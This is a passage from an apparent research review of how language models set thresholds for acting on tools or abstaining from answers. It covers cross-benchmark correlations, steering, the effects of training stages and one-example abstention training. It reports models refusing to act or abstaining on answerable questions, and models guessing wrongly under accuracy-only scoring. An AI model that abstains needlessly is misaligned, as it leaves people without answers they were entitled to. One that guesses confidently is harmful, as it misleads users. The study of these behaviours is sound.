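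A model's threshold on FlipAct did not consistently predict its criterion on BFCL or When2Call. The correlation with BFCL falls to +0.21 without the three models most ready to act on FlipAct. The correlation with When2Call changes from −0.01 to −0.46 when a looser cutoff adds two models with weaker sensitivity. OLMo-2 13B, which meets the looser cutoff, was the most ready to act of the 21 models on FlipAct (−2.31) but the most reluctant of them on When2Call (+1.18).

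The thresholds could still be related. With 18 models, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.47 in either direction. Most of the models also had similar thresholds on FlipAct, which makes a relationship harder to detect. But on When2Call and QuestBench, a threshold correlation as strong as the one for sensitivity is unlikely.

The models' overall tendency also differed between the tests. On FlipAct, 18 of the 21 models with a well-determined threshold were reluctant to act, but on When2Call at least 14 of the 21 leaned toward calling the tool. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *To Call or Not to Call* that six models from three families called tools too readily on When2Call.

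Two models can also rank differently on caution about actions than on caution about facts. Llama-3.1-8B abstained far more often than Gemma-2-9B on KGHaluBench, but Gemma was much more cautious on When2Call, with a criterion of +0.76 compared with −1.07 for Llama.

### Why a reliable threshold may not transfer

A test can measure a model's threshold reliably without predicting its threshold on another test. Suppose a model's measured threshold is the sum of a general tendency, which affects every test, and a specific response to one test's format and subject. Two halves of the same test share both parts, so they agree almost perfectly, but two different tests share only the general part. If the specific part has nine times the variance of the general part across models, the correlation between tests will be 0.1, even if both tests are perfectly reliable.

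The answers a test allows can be one source of this specific part. Dong and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text. On When2Call, JEV leaned strongly toward acting when it could only accept or reject the tool call, with a criterion of −1.15. When it could also choose to ask a question, its criterion was +0.02.

The prompt also affects the criterion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked open models whether a person or an AI had written various German texts. Swapping the order of the two answers moved the criterion by 0.78 on average but d′ by only 0.16. Laubrock concludes that the criterion is a property of the model and the prompt together. FlipAct uses one template for all its questions, which helps make its thresholds consistent but may also make them specific to that template.

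Models may also respond to the stakes differently, for example by treating a search as harmless but a rivet gun as risky. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the correlations are weak because they tested few models, because the benchmarks' formats differ or because models have no general threshold.

### Reluctance to act or a preference for "No"?

A model can also appear reluctant on FlipAct because it prefers the word "No". To separate this preference from reluctance to act, Dong and colleagues also asked a reversed question, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" endorses the action. A preference for "No" raises the threshold under the original wording and lowers it under the reversed one, so half the difference between the two thresholds measures the preference, and their average measures reluctance to act.

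Of the 16 models tested this way, the three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B appeared reluctant because of a preference for answering "No". Qwen3.5-27B's threshold of +3.07 in this experiment is the sum of a +3.24 preference for "No" and a reluctance of −0.17, which is close to neutral. The other 12 models were still reluctant after correcting for this preference. The similar thresholds of the Qwen3.5 models therefore reflect a shared preference for "No" more than a shared reluctance to act.

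In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) found the same habit when he asked five models questions about legal texts, wording each question several ways. In English, all five leaned toward "No" when asked whether a proposed answer was right. Four also leaned toward "No" when asked whether they disagreed with it, even though "No" then meant agreement.

The January release of Mistral-Small-24B, which both studies tested, showed this habit only slightly. It answered "No" to 58% of Braun's English questions about whether it agreed and "Yes" to 78% of those about whether it disagreed, so it usually rejected the proposed answer under either wording. It was also reluctant under both wordings on FlipAct, so for this one release, a tendency to reject proposals appeared on two very different tests.

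### Moving the threshold by training

Dong and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's threshold on FlipAct would change its behavior elsewhere. They recorded the model's internal activity when it answered "Yes" and when it answered "No", and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it answers, a technique called steering, makes it more likely to act. They then trained the original model to reproduce the steered copy's answers on 940 FlipAct questions, which made the change permanent.

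They did this with four models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B and the January release of Mistral-Small-24B. On questions held out from training, all four thresholds moved toward acting, by 1.0 to 4.4 points, although Gemma's change fell just short of statistical significance. No model's sensitivity changed significantly. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, changed both sensitivity and threshold.

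The shift carried over to six outside benchmarks: When2Call, When2Tool, QuestBench, a version of BFCL with the necessary function removed, and two tests of planning. The criterion moved toward acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that Dong and colleagues could score. Steering in a random direction before training had a smaller effect every time. Sensitivity stayed practically the same on the five benchmarks where it can be measured independently of the criterion. Accuracy rose by up to 6 points where a model had been too reluctant to act, but mostly fell where it had been too ready to.

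This result is compatible with the near-zero correlations, because the correlations compare different models, while the training result compares each model with itself before training. Two of the four models show how both findings can be true.

| Model | FlipAct threshold, before → after | When2Tool criterion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 → −2.11 | +0.42 → −0.16 |
| Mistral-Small-24B (January) | +3.47 → +0.19 | −1.44 → −1.96 |

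Mistral acted less readily than Qwen on FlipAct but much more readily on When2Tool. Training made both models more likely to act on both tests, without changing which model was more cautious on either. FlipAct can therefore show which way training has moved a model, even if it can't predict which of two models will be more cautious on another test.

Part of the shift came from a growing preference for answering "Yes". On FlipAct, training made Qwen3-8B endorse 30 percentage points more actions under the original wording but 11 points fewer under the reversed wordings. A general readiness to act would have raised both figures. Four of the six outside benchmarks also ask for a "Yes" or "No", so the same preference could explain the shifts on those four.

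To check this, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to copy a version of themselves that simply favored "Yes". On the four yes-or-no benchmarks, this training moved the criterion at least as far as the original method did. On When2Call and the BFCL test, which have no "Yes" answer, the original method moved the criterion further for both models. But those shifts were only 0.04 to 0.21, so they are modest evidence that the original method changed a general readiness to act.

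## How training sets a model's tendency to abstain

Dong and colleagues deliberately moved the thresholds of four models by training each one to copy a steered version of itself. Ordinary training moves thresholds too, and experiments on open models give some idea of when and by how much. They also suggest why one developer's models might abstain at similar rates, and why a single release can end the resemblance.

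### Confidence and a threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether models decide when to abstain by comparing an internal confidence signal with a threshold. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and first had each model answer them without an option to abstain. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave its chosen option, adjusted to match how often such answers were right. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry.

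A model's confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain in the second. For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, wording or topic, or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia.

The researchers also calculated each model's indifference point, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. It was about 38% for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on 27% of the questions, and about 77% for GPT-4o, which abstained on 57%. GPT-4o's figure depends on the statistical model used. The published coefficients for confidence alone imply about 56%, which is still well above Gemma's figure. Neither model had a sharp cutoff between abstaining and answering. For Gemma, each additional 10 percentage points of confidence lowered the odds of abstaining by about 43%.

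An indifference point describes a model's behavior under a particular prompt. On the original SimpleQA, which has no options and no advice to be careful, GPT-4o abstained on only 1% of questions.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma toward higher or lower confidence. They steered it using the difference in its internal activity between 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where that preference was weak. On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering, 7.0% when they raised its confidence the most, and 66.5% when they lowered it the most. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 53.7% at the highest confidence to 59.2% at the lowest. Lowering Gemma's confidence therefore made it abstain on many questions it could have answered correctly.

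About 67% of steering's effect came from changing Gemma's confidence, and another 26% came from changing how that confidence translated into abstention. Training could make a new version abstain more in either way, by lowering its confidence in its answers or by raising the confidence it needs to answer. The researchers suggest that models differ because they implicitly weigh errors against unnecessary abstentions differently, but leave open whether training causes this difference.

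### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) describes a related mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. It traces how the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, affect one another and the reply. Some features make the model more likely to say it cannot answer, and these are active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features that respond to familiar names suppress them.

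For example, when the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name suppressed the model's default of declining, and the model answered correctly. When they asked about "Michael Batkin", a name the model did not recognize, the default stayed active and the model declined. When they artificially activated the features for familiar names, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

The mechanism can also fail. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. A familiar name is only a rough sign that a model knows a particular fact about the person. This could help explain why models in HalluHard tended to abstain on invented works but often guessed about obscure real ones.

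The default responds to the format of a conversation with an assistant, which a model learns mainly in the later stages of training, so Anthropic's later training probably created or strengthened it. But the paper covers only a few examples in one model and includes no search for the same mechanism in GPT or Gemini models, so it can't show that the default is why Claude models became known for abstaining. The default also often fails to prevent guessing, since Claude 3.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 42% on AA-Omniscience.

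### How scoring can reward guessing

The 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, argues that other pressures in training favor guessing. Most leading benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Guessing has the higher average score at any confidence above zero, so developers who train and select models for high scores will tend to end up with models that guess.

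A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a model with confidence *p* can expect to gain:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of one point, as in the Omniscience Index, makes 50% the best threshold for answering, and a penalty of three points makes it 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the threshold in test prompts.

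In a test on SimpleQA, four leading models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but still guessed too often for the stated rule. Moon (2026) quotes their scores in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. At a threshold of 75%, Gemini 3 Pro lost an average of 0.05 points per question, Grok 4 lost 0.17, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.20 and GPT-5 lost 0.31. At 90%, each lost between 1.01 and 1.50 points. Each model would have done better by abstaining on every question, which would have scored zero.

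OpenAI's article uses two of the company's small reasoning models to illustrate the problem. The table gives their SimpleQA results and the hallucination rates calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% |

A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Per 100 questions, o4-mini answered 51 more but got only 2 more right.

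The comparison does not show what caused the difference in abstention, because OpenAI has not published how it trained either model. The argument about scoring applies to every developer, so it can explain why models in general guess, but differences between families need a further explanation, such as one developer giving benchmark scores less weight than another.

### Base models and instruction-tuned versions

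Open models provide more direct evidence, because researchers can compare a model before and after a stage of training. Developers tune a base model to follow instructions, usually starting with examples of good replies.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, since updated to cover newer models) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 4 at four sizes. The models could judge each conclusion true or false, or answer "Unknown". Every question had a true-or-false answer, so every abstention was wrong.

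Even within one generation of one model family, instruction tuning had very different effects on abstention in different models. At the two smaller sizes, the tuned versions abstained more than the base versions. On one of the two datasets, false abstention at these sizes rose by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each point of accuracy that tuning added. At the two larger sizes, tuning still improved accuracy but hardly changed how often the model abstained. As size increased, the abstention rate fell among the tuned versions and rose among the base versions.

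The choice of dataset also mattered. FLD consists of artificial logic puzzles that take up to 20 steps to solve, while FOLIO's puzzles are shorter and written in natural language. The next table gives the abstention rates of three commercial models on 500 questions from each dataset.

| Model | FLD | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 69.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 38.6% | 15.4% |

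The models ranked in the same order on both datasets, but they abstained about two to three times as often on FLD. They also abstained more on longer puzzles, although the rate could exceed 20% even on puzzles of one to three steps.

On average, the models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the questions that had no answer and 34.5% of those that did. However, replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described the random word as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers conclude that training may teach models to imitate abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

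They also examined three versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to find out which kind of training has this effect. They measured how much adding the "Unknown" option raised the log-probability of that answer in the model's final layer. The increase was 5.4 in the base model, 11.7 after tuning on example replies and only 0.6 in a version trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning (training by reward). This suggests that the model learned to use the option mainly from the example replies.

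### Abstention after each stage of training

Moon tested three successive versions of each of four open models. The first had been tuned on example replies. The second had also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two replies. The third was the released model, which in most cases had also gone through reinforcement learning. Moon asked each version 1,000 trivia questions and told it to abstain if it was less than 75% likely to be right. The table gives the abstention rates.

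| Model | After example replies | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 7% | 12% | 10% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3% | 3% | 5% |

Preference training raised OLMo 3's abstention rate by 22 percentage points but changed the other models' rates by at most 5 points. The final training stage had little effect on any of them.

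Preference training seems to have made OLMo 3 abstain more by raising the confidence it needs to answer, rather than by making it less certain. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, preference training made all four models more overconfident without making them noticeably more accurate. If OLMo 3 had become more confident and kept the same threshold, it would have abstained less. However, its confidence on multiple-choice questions may differ from its confidence on trivia.

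The models did not apply the threshold stated in the prompt. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the average abstention rate across all 12 versions by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have increased the rate. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average rate from 20% to 91%. With this line, changing the threshold made almost no difference.

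Moon then trained the released OLMo 3 model to follow stated thresholds, using 2,276 trivia questions and thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the trained models answered only about 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the trained models answered 93% to 94%. The same request raised the original model's answer rate from 38% to 97%. Training can therefore make a model appear very cautious under one prompt without making it cautious under a slightly different one.

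### Changing abstention with one example

Li and Gu (2026) show in *AbstentionOPSD* that training a model to abstain more can also take very little data. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models on a single problem, which asks for the cost of a payphone call but omits the initial price per minute. A frozen copy of each model received the problem with an instruction to answer if possible and abstain otherwise. They then trained the original model, which saw the problem without this instruction, to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. The training included no correct answer and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

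After ten updates, each based on 32 attempts at the payphone problem, they tested the models on 744 questions about mathematics, history and science.

| Model | Unanswerable: correctly abstained | Answerable: wrongly abstained | Answerable: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% → 64.1% | 0.3% → 0.3% | 84.7% → 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% → 86.1% | 0.0% → 3.2% | 90.6% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 85.9% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 92.1% → 89.1% |

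Training the 4B model on a mix of 1,120 answerable and unanswerable problems raised its correct abstentions to only 76.7%. Li and Gu think the answerable problems diluted the effect because the model and its instructed copy already agreed on them.

With the standard correction for zero counts, these figures give the 4B model a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.9 both before and after the one-example training. The criterion, which is positive when the model leans toward answering, fell from about 1.5 to 0.4. By this measure, the training changed the model's threshold for abstaining but not its ability to recognize unanswerable questions.

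Li and Gu's analysis of the model's internal activity supports this. A simple classifier could tell answerable from unanswerable questions almost equally well before and after training. Before training, the model's reasoning identified the missing information in nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. After training, that share was 4.5%.

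The effect depended on the missing information. When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the initial price and trained the 4B model on that version, it abstained correctly on 45.8% of unanswerable questions, slightly less than before training. The example's subject mattered less, since training on a request to answer "a general question", with no question attached, raised the rate to 76.2%. However, training on either of two intricate unanswerable problems had almost no effect.

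The method requires a model that already abstains more when instructed to. Li and Gu tested it only on Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and mainly on questions with missing or faulty information, so the method may not affect abstention on unknown facts in the same way. But the 4B and 8B models also began to abstain more on difficult science questions that had an answer, where a gap in the model's knowledge can resemble a missing premise.

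### Shared recipes and changed ones

Successive models are likely to learn similar habits if they share most of a developer's training recipe, which is its choice of data, rewards and stages. For example, OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B started from different base models, but Moon notes that nearly the same recipe turned them into assistants. Both abstained on 5% of the trivia questions.

OLMo 3 7B has the same developer and size as OLMo 2 7B but abstained on 70%. It had its own preference data, while the other three models in Moon's main comparison relied largely on Tülu 3's. The preference data cannot be the main reason for the difference, because OLMo 3 already abstained on 48% before preference training. The main cause must be its example replies, its base model or both.

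Alibaba's models changed in the opposite direction. On half of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 54% and Qwen3-8B on 6%. Adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply made their rates almost identical, at 89% and 91%. The same line reversed the order of the two OLMo models when Moon added it without stating a threshold, with OLMo 2 abstaining on 81% of questions and OLMo 3 on 58%. A new training recipe can therefore change how a model responds to particular wording more than it changes a general tendency to abstain.

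Pan and colleagues gave a Llama model and a Qwen model the same abstention training, and the Qwen model still abstained far more often on unanswerable mathematics problems. A family's tendency to abstain can therefore change when the developer replaces the base model, even if later training stays the same. Kirichenko and colleagues found that adding reasoning training can also sharply reduce abstention.

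Changes like these could produce a reversal as large as Gemini's between 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Google can say which of them did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their full training data, their rewards or the model versions from before each training stage, so outsiders can't tell whether similar Claude models share a deliberate policy, the same data or a common base model. It is also unclear how well results from open models apply to these companies' products. The open models with known training stages were mostly small, and in Moon's tests the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 abstained on 36% of questions, compared with 6% for the 7-billion-parameter version.
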